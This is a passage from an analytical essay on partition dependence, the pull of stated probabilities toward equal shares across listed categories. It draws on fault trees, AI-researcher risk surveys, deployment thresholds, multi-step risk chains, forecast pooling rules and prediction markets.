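Slovic and colleagues favour an explanation based on availability, the tendency to judge something as likely when examples come to mind easily. People may not think of worn spark plugs unless a branch labelled "ignition system" reminds them.

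Another possible explanation is that the categories are ambiguous. With the starting branch removed, someone might put a faulty starter motor under "battery" because it seems to fit better there than under "all other problems".

People may also trust the list and infer that anything missing from it is rare. Similarly, participants in an experiment may give the answer they think the experimenter wants, which is called a demand effect.

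In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tried to separate the effects of availability, ambiguity and trust, which they call credibility. They varied the credibility of the tree's cover story. In a separate task, they observed which causes people generated for a fault, to isolate the effect of availability.

*Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* argues that availability, ambiguity and demand effects can't fully account for partition dependence. The students in Fox and Clemen's stock-index experiment showed partition dependence even though a range such as "4,000 or below" left nothing to forget or misread, and they could see that the ranges were arbitrary.

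But counting categories can't fully account for the fault trees either. The starting, ignition, mischief and "other" branches make up four of the seven lines on the full tree and one of the four on the first pruned tree. A student who knew nothing and only counted lines would have given these branches 57% on the full tree and 25% on the pruned one, a fall of 32 points. The actual answers fell by 33 points, from 46.8% to 14.0%, even though the students clearly used what they knew, since they gave the battery five times as much as mischief.

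The weighted-average formula limits how much counting can explain. It gives each of the seven branches at least (1 − λ)/7, and mischief got only 5.1%, so 1 − λ, the weight on the prior, can't be more than 0.36. Counting would then explain at most 11 of the 33 points. If the formula is roughly right, forgotten or misfiled causes must account for most of the rest.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has repeatedly surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned different question wordings to respondents to see how much the wording mattered.

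| Estimate | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Year with a 50% chance that machines can do everything better and more cheaply than people | 2047 ("every task") | 2116 ("all occupations") |
| Years until a 50% chance of the "every task" milestone | 17 (respondents name a year for each probability) | 34 (respondents name a probability for each year) |
| Share of respondents who give at least 10% to human extinction or similar disempowerment | 47% (caused by AI advances) | 51% (caused by human inability to control AI) |
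| Share who give at least 10% to an extinction-level outcome | 41% to 51% (three separate questions) | 38% ("extremely bad", one of five outcomes) |

The most striking difference, the 69 years between tasks and occupations, is probably not a partition effect, since neither question divides the possibilities more finely than the other. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and named a job likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of the hardest case first could easily lead them to give a later date.

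The two questions also differed in that only the one about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. In an earlier version of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest that some people may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or taken "automatable" to mean that employers would actually adopt the machines.

The difference between 17 and 34 years isn't a partition effect either. Respondents who named probabilities were usually asked about dates 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. A pull towards 1/2 would not move a 50% answer. The three dates also divide the future into four intervals, and someone who spread belief evenly over them would reach 50% at 20 years. Averaging that even spread with a belief that reaches 50% at 17 years gives a date between 17 and 20 years away, well short of 34.

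AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) found a higher median estimate for a narrower extinction risk than for a broader one. The median was 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI advances, and 10% when the question specified human inability to control AI. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more probable. AI Impacts suggests the difference may be due to chance, because different people answered each version, or the more specific scenario may have seemed more likely because it sounded representative.

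The difference could still be due to chance, even with the larger 2023 sample. In one group, 47% of 1,321 people gave an answer of at least 10%, compared with 51% of 661 people in the other. That difference has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so it isn't quite significant at the usual level. But because one share is just below half and the other just above, the two medians fell on different sides of 10%. When answers cluster at round numbers, medians can exaggerate a small change.

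Counting the possibilities can't explain this reversal, because both questions suggest the same two. If the reversal is real, it seems to fit better with support theory, in which naming a cause brings more evidence to mind.

### The question with five outcomes

The last comparison in the table is the best candidate for a partition effect. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of advanced AI: extremely good, on balance good, neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The ignorance prior for the worst outcome is 1/5 on this list and 1/2 on a yes/no question, so the list should produce lower answers.

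It did, slightly. The worst outcome on the list should also be more probable than extinction or disempowerment, because it could include other disasters and because respondents had to assume that the advanced machines would exist. But the medians hardly differ. The list's median was 5%, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports medians of 5% or 10% for the three extinction questions. Respondents saw the list first, so some may have tried to keep their later answers consistent with it.

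In the 2022 answers, the mean probabilities for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%, all fairly close to the 20% that the ignorance prior gives each outcome. But optimists and pessimists with no bias could average out to similar numbers. A quarter of respondents gave the worst outcome 0%, which the weighted average can't produce unless those respondents put no weight on the prior.

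A future survey could test this by splitting "extremely bad" into "human extinction" and "another extremely bad outcome" for a random half of respondents, giving them six lines instead of five. If the two lines together received more probability than the single line, that would be a partition effect, provided the wording made clear that both versions covered the same outcomes.

Another part of the 2023 survey had a line for "other", as a fault tree does. Of the 1,345 people who rated how much concern 11 AI-related scenarios deserve, only 115 added a scenario of their own. Three quarters of them considered their added scenario a substantial or extreme concern. The list may have covered what most people worried about, or the unlisted worries may not have come to mind. The comparison with fault trees is loose, because writing in a scenario takes more effort than rating one and the ratings weren't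 probabilities.

### Larger effects from the scale and the respondents

Some differences between risk estimates are far too large for partition dependence to explain. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered with a percentage. When they answered in the form "1 in X", it was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times smaller. Both versions of the question had the same two outcomes, extinction or no extinction by 2100.

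In an older study by Slovic and colleagues, four groups estimated how deadly various conditions were, with each group using a different form of number. The researchers converted the answers to deaths per 100,000 people affected. For heart attacks, the average was 13,011 among people who estimated the death rate directly, but 131 among people who estimated how many survived for each person who died. The actual figure was 16,250. Again, each question had only two outcomes, death or survival, so the form of the number must have caused the difference.

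The choice of respondents also affects the estimate. According to Grace and colleagues, in a 2022 forecasting exercise by Karger and colleagues, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 3% among AI experts. Among general experts on existential risk it was 4.75%, more than twelve times the superforecasters' figure. Changing the list of scenarios can still move an estimate across a fixed limit, but it is rarely the main reason two published estimates disagree.

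### Crossing a threshold

Suppose the evidence alone would lead an evaluator to estimate a 5% chance that a model will cause serious harm. Company policy forbids deployment if the stated risk is above 10%. The evaluator puts a weight of λ = 0.9 on the evidence, so they are less influenced by the choice of categories than Fox and Clemen's decision analysts.

On a yes/no form, the weighted average is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 9.5%, and the company deploys the model. Another form lists five routes to harm and one line for "none". The routes make up five of the six categories, so their combined probability is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 5/6 = 12.8%, and the company does not deploy the model.

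A form can also split the safe outcomes. With one line for harm and five for different harmless results, the same belief produces an answer of 6.2%. The odds formula gives smaller differences:

| Form | Weighted average | Odds formula |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful outcome, five safe ones | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Harm or no harm | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| Five routes to harm, one safe outcome | 12.8% | 7.7% |

Under the odds formula, none of the three answers crosses 10%, but with a limit of 7%, the answer to the last form would again fall on the opposite side of the limit from the other two. So the danger is greatest when the evaluator's belief is already close to the limit, or when the evaluator gives very little weight to the evidence.

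With the weighted average, the yes/no form and the five-route form lead to different decisions for any belief between about 1.9% and 5.6%. Most of the increase in the total comes from the first few splits. Even with hundreds of routes, the total can't exceed 0.045 + 0.1 = 14.5%.

### Chains of steps

A risk model may multiply the probabilities of a chain of steps instead of adding the probabilities of separate routes to a disaster. Each step's probability is conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If a disaster needs five steps, each with a probability of 0.90, the chance of all five is 0.90⁵ ≈ 0.59.

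If the evaluator answers a yes/no question about each step with λ = 0.9, every 0.90 becomes 0.86. The product is then 0.86⁵ = 0.47, so lowering each step by 4 points lowers the final estimate by 12 points, from 0.59. A single yes/no question about the whole disaster would have given 0.58.

When the steps are unlikely, the chain overstates the risk. Five steps at 0.20 have a true product of 0.03%, but each becomes 0.23, and the product doubles to 0.06%. The direct question would give 5%, because the weighted average never falls below that when λ = 0.9. With these formulas, the chain always gives a lower number than a direct yes/no question, but it understates the true risk only if most of the steps are likely.

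Someone who knows nothing would give each step a probability of 1/2, so their answer would depend only on the number of steps. The forecaster Nate Silver came close to this in 2015 when he divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance of the nomination. Treating the 17 candidates as equally likely to win would have given him about 6%. Trump won, but one result can't show that either estimate was unreasonable.

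### Do multi-step estimates understate risk?

The best-known chain for AI risk is in a 2021 report on power-seeking AI by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. He multiplied six probabilities (65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%) and got about a 5% chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls this kind of reasoning the multiple-stage fallacy and uses Silver's forecast as an example. His main complaint is that people estimate each step without fully imagining that the earlier ones have happened. If the first three steps of a disaster have occurred, the world is probably one in which the fourth is likely too. People are also reluctant to give a step a probability of 98% or 99%, and a single chain leaves out other ways of reaching the same outcome.

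Slovic and colleagues describe an engineering example of the first problem, a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. It damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together. If each system had a 1 in 10 chance of failing independently, the chance of losing all five would be 1 in 100,000. But if there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fire that disables them all, the true risk is at least 100 times higher.

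Defenders of chains reply that direct estimates have their own problems. A vivid story can seem more likely than a broader event that includes it, which may be why AI researchers gave a higher median probability to extinction through loss of control than to the broader event. Writing down the steps shows which one two people disagree about and makes it harder to overlook that several things have to go wrong.

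The same method can also overstate risk if the chain leads to safety. Nate Soares, another researcher who expects advanced AI to be very dangerous, argues that many separate things must go right to avoid disaster. If five things must go right and each has a probability of 0.90, the chance of disaster is 41%. If the bias lowers each probability to 0.86, that chance rises to 53%. So the same bias can make people err in opposite directions, depending on whether they multiply steps towards disaster or towards safety.

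Partition dependence seems to be a minor part of this dispute. Removing an assumed pull towards 1/2 with λ = 0.9 from each of Carlsmith's six numbers raises their product only from 5.1% to 5.6%, because the corrections to the likely and unlikely steps largely cancel. The result could change far more if the later probabilities don't properly assume the earlier steps, or if many other routes exist. Potash's experiments on models also give no general reason to prefer one method.

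### Acting on a stated probability

An evaluator who uses a limit of 10% needs to know which form the limit was set for. For a person with λ = 0.9, a yes/no answer of 10% reflects a belief of 5.6%. The same belief would produce an answer of 13.3% on the form with five routes. A company that switched to the longer form but kept the 10% limit would make its policy stricter, perhaps without meaning to.

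The limit must also apply to a stated total. In the example with five routes, each route might get about 2.6%, so an evaluator who checked only the separate lines would find nothing above the 10% limit, although the total is about 13%. The probabilities can be added only if no more than one route can be the answer. If misuse and loss of control each have a 5% chance, and there is a 2% chance that both happen, the chance of at least one is 8%, not 10%. A form can avoid this double counting by asking for the first or main cause of harm.

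The line for "other" needs as much care as the named routes. Suppose a committee shortens the form by deleting two routes that had been getting 2% each, and expects "other" to rise by four points. If the fault-tree results carried over, "other" would rise by only about one or two points. In the first fault-tree experiment, the remainder could go only to other causes of failure. On this form, some of it could go to "none", which would lower the stated risk even though the actual risk had not fallen.

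Changing the list also makes estimates harder to compare over time. A rise from 9.5% to 12.8% might mean that the evidence has become more worrying or that someone has added four lines to the list. For this reason, AI Impacts keeps nearly all its questions identical from one survey to the next. It also continues to use several wordings because earlier answers varied with the wording.

A limit set for people's estimates can't be used when a model supplies the probability, because the model's errors may go in the opposite direction, as they do in Qwen3.8-27B's first-token probabilities. An evaluator who switches models or changes the readout would therefore have to set the limit again, using the same list and "other" line that the model will be given in actual use.

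## How should reports made on different categories be combined?

Reports made on different categories should usually be averaged, but only after each one is corrected for the categories its judge was given. Averaging alone does not remove the pull towards 1/n, and some common ways of adjusting the numbers discard the information needed to remove it.

Suppose Mara, Ivo and Tess all have evidence that gives Sunday a probability of 0.20 of being the hottest day of next week, and each other day 0.133. Mara divides 100% among the seven days. Ivo chooses between "Sunday" and "some other day". Tess answers a separate yes/no question about each day. If all three follow the weighted-average formula with λ = 0.7, they report:

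| Judge | Sunday | Each other day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara (seven categories) | 0.183 | 0.136 | 1.00 |
| Ivo (two categories) | 0.290 | 0.710 for all six together | 1.00 |
| Tess (seven yes/no questions) | 0.290 | 0.243 | 1.75 |

Someone who saw only these reports would think that Mara disagreed with the others about Sunday and that Tess couldn't add.

### Finding common categories

Two reports share an event if its probability can be worked out from either report. Mara's probabilities for the six days other than Sunday sum to 0.817, so her report can be compared with Ivo's on "Sunday" and "some other day". The comparison discards how she divided the 0.817 among those six days. It also doesn't remove the effect of listing seven days, because her 0.183 for Sunday still reflects a starting point of 1/7.

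The same problem comes up in science. *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (Pettigrew, 2022) describes one climate scientist who gives a probability that sea levels will rise by at least 60 cm by 2100, and another who gives separate probabilities for rises of 60–80 cm, 80–100 cm and more than 100 cm. The only event they share is a rise of at least 60 cm, so combining their reports on that event alone discards the second scientist's probability for a rise of more than 100 cm.

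Sometimes two reports have no informative event in common. If a fourth judge reports only on "weekday" and "weekend", the only event whose probability can be worked out from both this report and Ivo's is that some day will be the hottest, which is certain. Subtracting one judge's probability from another's is risky. If the fourth judge gives the weekend 0.25, subtracting Ivo's 0.29 for Sunday leaves Saturday with a probability of −0.04.

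Merging categories can also hide signs that a judge is unreliable. *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013) describes a man who consults two professors and, suspecting that many professors are eccentric, also asks each for the probability that Nixon was an extraterrestrial. He would want to ignore a professor who gave this any positive probability, but he couldn't if he merged the answers before looking at them.

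### Averaging or multiplying

A linear pool is a weighted average of the judges' probabilities. A geometric pool, also called a logarithmic pool, multiplies them. With two judges and equal weights, it takes the square root of the product of their probabilities for each category, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

Suppose one judge gives three events probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The linear pool gives the first event 0.40. If we merge the other two events before pooling, the reports become (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and the linear pool still gives 0.40. The geometric pool gives the first event 0.41 if we pool all three events and 0.38 if we merge first. So the geometric pool adds its own partition dependence, even when both judges are coherent.

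*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) calls agreement between the two orders the marginalization property. The statistician Kevin McConway proved in 1981 that, with three or more categories, linear pools are the only rules with this property, provided that the pool gives zero probability to any event that every judge gives zero. Under such a rule, merging everything except an event A into "not A" doesn't change the pooled probability of A, so that probability can depend only on the judges' probabilities for A. Since the pooled probabilities for A and B must sum to the pooled probability for "A or B", the rule has to be a weighted sum of the judges' probabilities.

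The geometric pool has a different advantage, which is that it gives the same result whether the judges update before pooling or we update the pooled result. Suppose we learn that the third event is impossible. The geometric pool gives the first event 0.586 in either order, while the linear pool gives 0.583 in one order and 0.615 in the other. According to *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015), among rules that score each category using only the judges' numbers for that category, geometric pools whose weights sum to 1 are the only ones for which the order never matters.

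No rule that draws on more than one judge can pass both tests. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) also reports the objection that this doesn't matter, because a pooled probability isn't any one person's belief and so needn't behave like one. But an organisation that changes its forms from year to year has a practical reason to prefer the linear pool, which gives the same estimate whether someone merges the categories before or after combining the reports.

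A geometric pool also gives an event a probability of zero if any judge with a positive weight does. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats this veto as useful for members of a group who want to rule out an outcome they detest, but it is a hazard for probability judgments. Jev gave "banking" a probability of zero for a request to pay an electricity bill. A geometric pool that included Jev's judgment would have kept it at zero even if a hundred other judges had favoured "banking".

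### Filling the gaps

We can also fill in the probabilities that each judge left out, instead of merging categories. In Pettigrew's example, exactly one of X, Y and Z must be true. One judge gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, while another gives 0.2 to X and 0.6 to Y but doesn't mention Z. Averaging the available numbers gives 0.15, 0.50 and 0.50, which sum to 1.15. But the second judge's numbers imply a probability of 0.2 for Z, and including it gives averages of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.35, which sum to 1. Pettigrew argues that a pooling rule should always treat such implied probabilities as if the judge had stated them.

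In harder cases, the reports don't determine the missing numbers. If one judge says only that X has a probability of 0.8, and another says only that Y does, Pettigrew would fill each gap with the least opinionated numbers available. Dividing the remaining 0.2 equally between the other two categories gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), and averaging these gives a linear pool of (0.45, 0.45, 0.10). The aim is to avoid attributing to people opinions they haven't expressed.

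However, this brings back the ignorance prior. If someone splits Z into two categories, each judge's remaining 0.2 is divided among three categories instead of two, and the pooled probability of Z rises from 0.10 to 0.13. The probabilities that the analyst fills in for the judges therefore depend on the partition. With a linear pool, this affects only events that some judge didn't address. For example, however we divide Ivo's 0.71 among the six other days, his contribution to Sunday is still 0.29.

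### Repairing a report that doesn't sum to one

Tess's answers must be corrected before they can be pooled, because "some other day" would otherwise get a probability of 1.46. Two simple methods are rescaling and least-squares projection. Suppose a judge gives three competing events probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, which total 1.2. Rescaling divides each by 1.2, giving 0.417, 0.333 and 0.25. Least-squares projection finds the coherent probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from the originals. Here it subtracts a third of the 0.2 excess from each, giving 0.433, 0.333 and 0.233.

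Projection is guaranteed to improve the judge's Brier score, whichever event happens. If the score is the sum of the squared differences rather than their average, the improvement here is 0.013 in every case. For example, the score goes from 0.500 to 0.487 if the first event happens. Rescaling worsens the score to 0.514 if the first event happens, but improves it more than projection does if either of the others happens.

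The guaranteed gain is small, and it applies to the total score, not to each event. Projection can also reduce a rare event's probability to zero. If the answers are 0.70, 0.48 and 0.02, projection changes them to 0.61, 0.39 and 0, while rescaling only lowers the last one to 0.017. A risk estimate shouldn't rule out a rare disaster because the judge assigned too much probability to the other possibilities.

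Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, asks whether to repair each judge's report before averaging or average first and repair the result. The order doesn't matter with projection, as long as projecting doesn't push any probability to zero, but it does matter with rescaling. Suppose a second judge gives the three events 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The average of the two original reports is 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, which already sums to 1. If we rescale each report first, the average is 0.33, 0.29 and 0.38.

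Neither method removes partition dependence. Projection subtracts 0.107 from each of Tess's answers, giving 0.183 for Sunday and 0.136 for each other day, exactly what Mara reported. In effect, it replaces a pull towards 1/2 with a pull towards 1/7. Rescaling gives Sunday 0.166, even further from the 0.20 that Tess's evidence supports. (Rescaling also failed to reconcile Jev's yes/no answers with its answers to a list.)

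### Coherent approximation

The computer scientist Moshe Vardi and the psychologist Daniel Osherson extended projection to panels of judges in 2006. Their coherent approximation principle finds the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest total squared distance from all the probabilities the judges gave. It can include judges who are incoherent or skip questions.

Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, show that averaging can produce incoherent probabilities even when every judge is coherent. Alice gives event p a probability of 0.75 and event q 0.20. Bob gives p 0.60 and "p and q" 0.40. Chris gives zero to both q and "p and q". The averages are 0.675 for p, 0.10 for q and 0.20 for "p and q", but q must be at least as probable as "p and q". Coherent approximation changes q and "p and q" to 0.15 each and leaves p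 at 0.675.

The answer is hard to compute. With n yes/no variables there are 2ⁿ combinations, and the method Osherson and Vardi proposed took many hours for a panel of reasonable size. Predd and colleagues use the fact that people usually forecast simple events with no more than about three parts. Their algorithm cycles repeatedly through small groups of related forecasts, making each group coherent in turn. Each step brings the forecasts closer to every coherent set of probabilities, or at least no further away. On several real datasets, the algorithm was orders of magnitude faster than earlier tools.

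Pettigrew objects that the result depends on how many numbers each judge writes down. The principle gives Sunday a probability of 0.232 when applied to all the reports from Mara, Ivo and Tess. If Ivo leaves out his 0.71 for "some other day", which his 0.29 already implies, the result drops to 0.215. Pettigrew proves that switching to another smooth measure of distance can't fix this. Repairing each report before averaging avoids the problem and gives 0.219.

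There is reasonable evidence that these methods improve accuracy. Predd and colleagues report that coherent approximation made panel members' forecasts more accurate in several of Osherson and Vardi's experiments. Later researchers also gave more weight to more coherent judges, measuring incoherence by the distance between a judge's report and its repaired version. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues cite improvements from this weighting in forecasts of sports, the economy and US presidential elections.

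Collins and colleagues also reanalysed six experiments from two earlier studies. In one, *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, 58 students judged four linked statements on each of 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong, Buzz Aldrin or either of them was the first person on the moon. Weighting by coherence worked for these questions and for the statistical problems in the other study. But very strong weighting sometimes reduced accuracy, and coherence on one task was a poor predictor of accuracy on another. The method also worked less well when the question format made coherence trivial.

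Weighting these reports by coherence would penalise Tess for the form she was given, although she, Mara and Ivo all have the same belief. Mara's answers had to sum to 1, and Ivo only had to subtract from 100%, so both have an incoherence of zero, while Tess's is 0.28.

### Solving for the underlying belief

If we know how the categories distort a report, we can try to undo the distortion. Ivo's and Mara's answers for Sunday give two equations:

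0.290 = λq + (1 − λ)/2

0.183 = λq + (1 − λ)/7

Subtracting removes q and leaves 0.107 = (1 − λ) × 5/14. So 1 − λ is 0.3, λ is 0.7, and the belief q is (0.29 − 0.15)/0.7 = 0.20.

This requires the weighted average to be the right formula, both judges to use the categories they were shown, and neither answer to contain much random error. It also requires Ivo and Mara to have the same λ and the same belief, which is the most doubtful assumption. Fox and Clemen found that people who know more about a subject depend less on the categories, so experts and novices shouldn't share a λ.

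A difference in belief between the judges is more harmful. Suppose Mara's evidence leads her to believe that Sunday has a probability of only 0.10, so she reports 0.113. The equations treat the whole gap between her report and Ivo's as bias and give a belief of 0.08, which is lower than either of them holds. If her evidence leads her to 0.40 instead, the equations give a λ above 1, which is at least a sign that something is wrong. An analyst with many judges can avoid much of this problem by assigning the lists at random and comparing the two groups' average answers, because the groups' average beliefs should be similar.

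Tess's belief can be estimated from her report without a second judge. Under the weighted average, seven yes/no answers should sum to 1 + 5(1 − λ)/2. Her total of 1.75 gives λ = 0.7, and her 0.29 for Sunday then gives a belief of 0.20. The excess over 1 made her report look careless, but it shows how far the yes/no format moved her answers toward 1/2. Adjusting the answers to sum to 1 first would have removed that evidence.

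*Entropy Regularized Belief Reporting* (Suleymanov, 2025) recovers beliefs in a similar way but with a different formula, in which the judge's reported probability for each category is proportional to the belief raised to the power λ. For a yes/no question, the belief's odds are therefore the reported odds raised to the power 1/λ. Suleymanov chooses λ so that the recovered beliefs sum to 1.

Suleymanov tested the formula on data from 308 students at Berkeley who had estimated how many heads would come up in ten tosses of a fair coin. The true probabilities are known, so it is possible to see which λ best fits each way of dividing the outcomes:

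| Categories | Best-fitting λ |
|---|---|
| Each number of heads from 0 to 10 | 0.82 |
| 0–3, 4, 5, 6, 7–10 | 2.17 |
| 0–4, 5, 6–10 | 0.05 |
| A yes/no question for each number | 0.70 |

A λ above 1 means that the students exaggerated the differences between categories, and a λ near 0 means that they gave each category almost the same probability. When beliefs recovered from the yes/no questions replaced the true probabilities, the first two values moved closer to 1, to 0.91 and 1.39, but the value for three categories hardly changed (0.09).

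The same students leaned strongly towards equal shares on one list and not at all on another, which is a serious problem for any correction that uses the λ estimated from one list to correct answers on another. Correcting their three-category answers directly is no better, since it means raising them to about the twentieth power, which would greatly magnify small errors. The yes/no questions look like the safest basis for a correction, because a single λ fitted all eleven fairly well.

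Corrections designed for people may also fail on models. With the λ of 0.72 that fits Jev's average answers, correcting a yes/no answer of 0.01 gives an impossible probability, (0.01 − 0.14)/0.72 = −0.18. Suleymanov's formula can't produce a negative probability, but nobody appears to have tested it on a typed-decision model.

### Using differences between answers

The method in Clemen and Ulu's *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* corrects one judge at a time. It subtracts the judge's probability for one yes/no question from their probability for another, which cancels the prior.

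Here is how such a correction can work with three events. Suppose a judge's evidence gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. With λ = 0.7, the judge answers 0.29 for A, 0.36 for B, 0.50 for "A or B" and 0.64 for "A or C". We then take three differences:

- for A, "A or B" minus B, or 0.50 − 0.36 = 0.14
- for B, "A or B" minus A, or 0.50 − 0.29 = 0.21
- for C, "A or C" minus A, or 0.64 − 0.29 = 0.35

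These sum to 0.70, which is λ. Dividing each by the total recovers 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. For a continuous quantity such as a temperature, the analyst can ask for the probability that it will be below each of several values and use the differences between successive answers in the same way.

The method doesn't need two judges with the same belief, and it doesn't depend heavily on the exact formula. If the judge instead follows Suleymanov's formula with λ = 0.7, the same steps give 0.195, 0.305 and 0.500. However, the method requires extra questions and adds noise. If each answer is typically off by 0.03, the difference between two answers is typically off by 0.042, which is a large error when the difference is 0.14. Clemen and Ulu call their own evidence for the method preliminary.

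### Letting experts keep their own categories

Robert Bordley's *Combining the Opinions of Experts Who Partition Events Differently* (2009) argues that experts often think about a problem in different ways, and that forcing a common partition on them could make their answers less informative. In Bordley's approach, each expert uses their own partition, and a client then treats the resulting probabilities as information for updating the client's own beliefs.

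A simplified version shows why this can keep information that merging would lose. Suppose the client starts with one imaginary case in each of three categories, A, B and C, and counts each expert's opinion as ten cases. One expert gives A 0.5, B 0.3 and C 0.2, which adds five, three and two cases. The other gives A 0.4 and "B or C" 0.6, which adds four cases of A and six of "B or C". The client now has 10 cases of A out of 23, a probability of 0.43. Because the second expert didn't separate B from C, the client divides the other 13 cases between them in a ratio of four to three, based on the imaginary cases and the first expert's numbers. B gets a probability of 0.32 and C gets 0.24.

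Each expert affects only the comparisons they made. But the client has to decide how many cases each expert's report should count as. The client also starts by giving each category an equal share, so the client's choice of categories still has some influence on the result. If the client takes the experts' numbers at face value, any bias towards 1/n in them will also carry over into the combined estimate.

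### Do markets remove the bias?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price can be read as a probability. *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field* (Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues, 2013) found partition dependence in market prices, although economists might expect informed traders to correct mistaken prices.

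In a laboratory experiment, 192 people traded contracts on financial, sporting and weather events. The researchers divided each range of outcomes into four intervals, then merged the lowest two for one group of traders and the highest two for another. In a Münster temperature market described by The Journalist's Resource, one group traded separate contracts for 20–23.9°C and for 24°C or more at 0.354 and 0.496, a total of 0.850. The other group traded a single contract for the same range at 0.707. The total for the separate contracts exceeded the single contract's price by an average of 0.267 for financial events, 0.229 for sports and 0.149 for weather.

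Each group saw three intervals, so the ignorance prior for the disputed range was 2/3 in one group and 1/3 in the other. If prices follow the weighted average, the gaps imply a weight on the prior of 0.80 for finance, 0.69 for sports and 0.45 for weather, all well above the 0.25 for Fox and Clemen's decision analysts.

Traders in the experiment could not profit from the mismatch, because nobody could buy in one group and sell in the other. Where a market lists both the parts and the whole, a trader can make a Dutch book, buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other for a sure profit. Even then, trading may correct the mismatch slowly or incompletely. *The extent of price misalignment in prediction markets* (Rothschild and Pennock, 2014) found persistent mismatches between the prices of logically related contracts.

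Such trading would only make prices coherent. Prices for seven days can all be biased towards 1/7 and still sum to 1, so a trader who suspects this bias has to bet on a better forecast, which could be wrong.

Evidence from outside the laboratory points the same way. In a game lasting several weeks, 456 people bet on basketball and football results. Their own probability judgments for separate intervals exceeded those for merged ones by a median of 0.20 for basketball and 0.15 for football. Caltech's *Psychology Influences Markets* describes data from 153 real markets on economic statistics, run by Deutsche Bank and Goldman Sachs, where prices leaned towards equal probabilities. It also describes data from 6.3 million racehorse starts, in which bettors overrated long shots more when fewer horses ran, as a pull towards 1/n predicts. Nobody assigned the categories at random in these markets,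 so other explanations are possible. Sonnemann and colleagues concede this for each dataset taken alone, but argue that no other theory explains all of them.

Bookmakers' odds are harder to interpret. The psychologist Peter Ayton related them to support theory in *How to Be Incoherent and Seductive* (1997). The probabilities implied by a bookmaker's odds sum to more than 1 because the bookmaker builds in a profit. If that profit adds 0.02 to the probability of each outcome, three possible results sum to 1.06 and twenty possible scores sum to 1.40, without any bias. A bookmaker whose customers overrate specific outcomes also has good reason to offer shorter odds on them. The odds may therefore reflect the customers' partition dependence even if the bookmaker doesn't share it.

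### Averaging many copies of one model

A cheap way to imitate a panel is to ask one model the same question many times and average the answers. This reduces noise but not shared errors. If each answer has a shared error b and independent random errors of typical size s, the average of k answers has a typical error of:

√(b² + s²/k)

Suppose a list of options makes answers 0.09 too high on average, and individual answers typically vary by 0.06 around that average. One copy's answer then has a typical error of 0.108. Averaging the answers of a hundred copies reduces the error to 0.090, and averaging a million would leave it at about 0.090. The answers would agree closely, which could make the average look more trustworthy than it is. Jev's answers barely change between identical requests, so averaging them would remove hardly any error.

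The squared error of an average equals the judges' average squared error minus the variance of their answers. So judges gain nothing from averaging identical answers, but Ivo and Mara gain because his answer is above their shared belief of 0.20 and hers is below it. Their average, 0.236, is closer to 0.20 than his answer but further from it than hers.

Giving different lists to different copies of a model could therefore help where repeating one list can't, but it wouldn't remove the bias. If half the copies are given two categories and half are given seven, the average is pulled towards the midpoint of 1/2 and 1/7, about 0.32, and is unbiased only if the right answer happens to be there. Mixing different models is no more reliable. Jev's yes/no answers for three labels sum to 1.14 on average and Qwen's first-token answers to 0.71, so an equal mixture would sum to about 0.93. That is closer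 to 1 than either model's sum, but only because two unrelated errors happen to offset each other.

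## Which ways of asking or training reduce the dependence?

For models, training on regrouped questions has reduced the dependence most. Adding up a model's answers to the most detailed question is an easier fix where it applies. For people, knowing the subject helps, but researchers haven't found a way of asking that reliably removes the bias.

### Asking people differently

Asking one person about two partitions avoids the assumption, needed with Ivo and Mara, that two judges share a belief, but the person's second answer may depend on the first. Prava, Clemen and colleagues (2016), in *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys*, studied online and workbook surveys in which experts answer a series of questions about a continuous quantity. They model each stated probability as a weighted average of a partition-dependence term, the expert's underlying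 probability, and two anchors from the expert's earlier answers.

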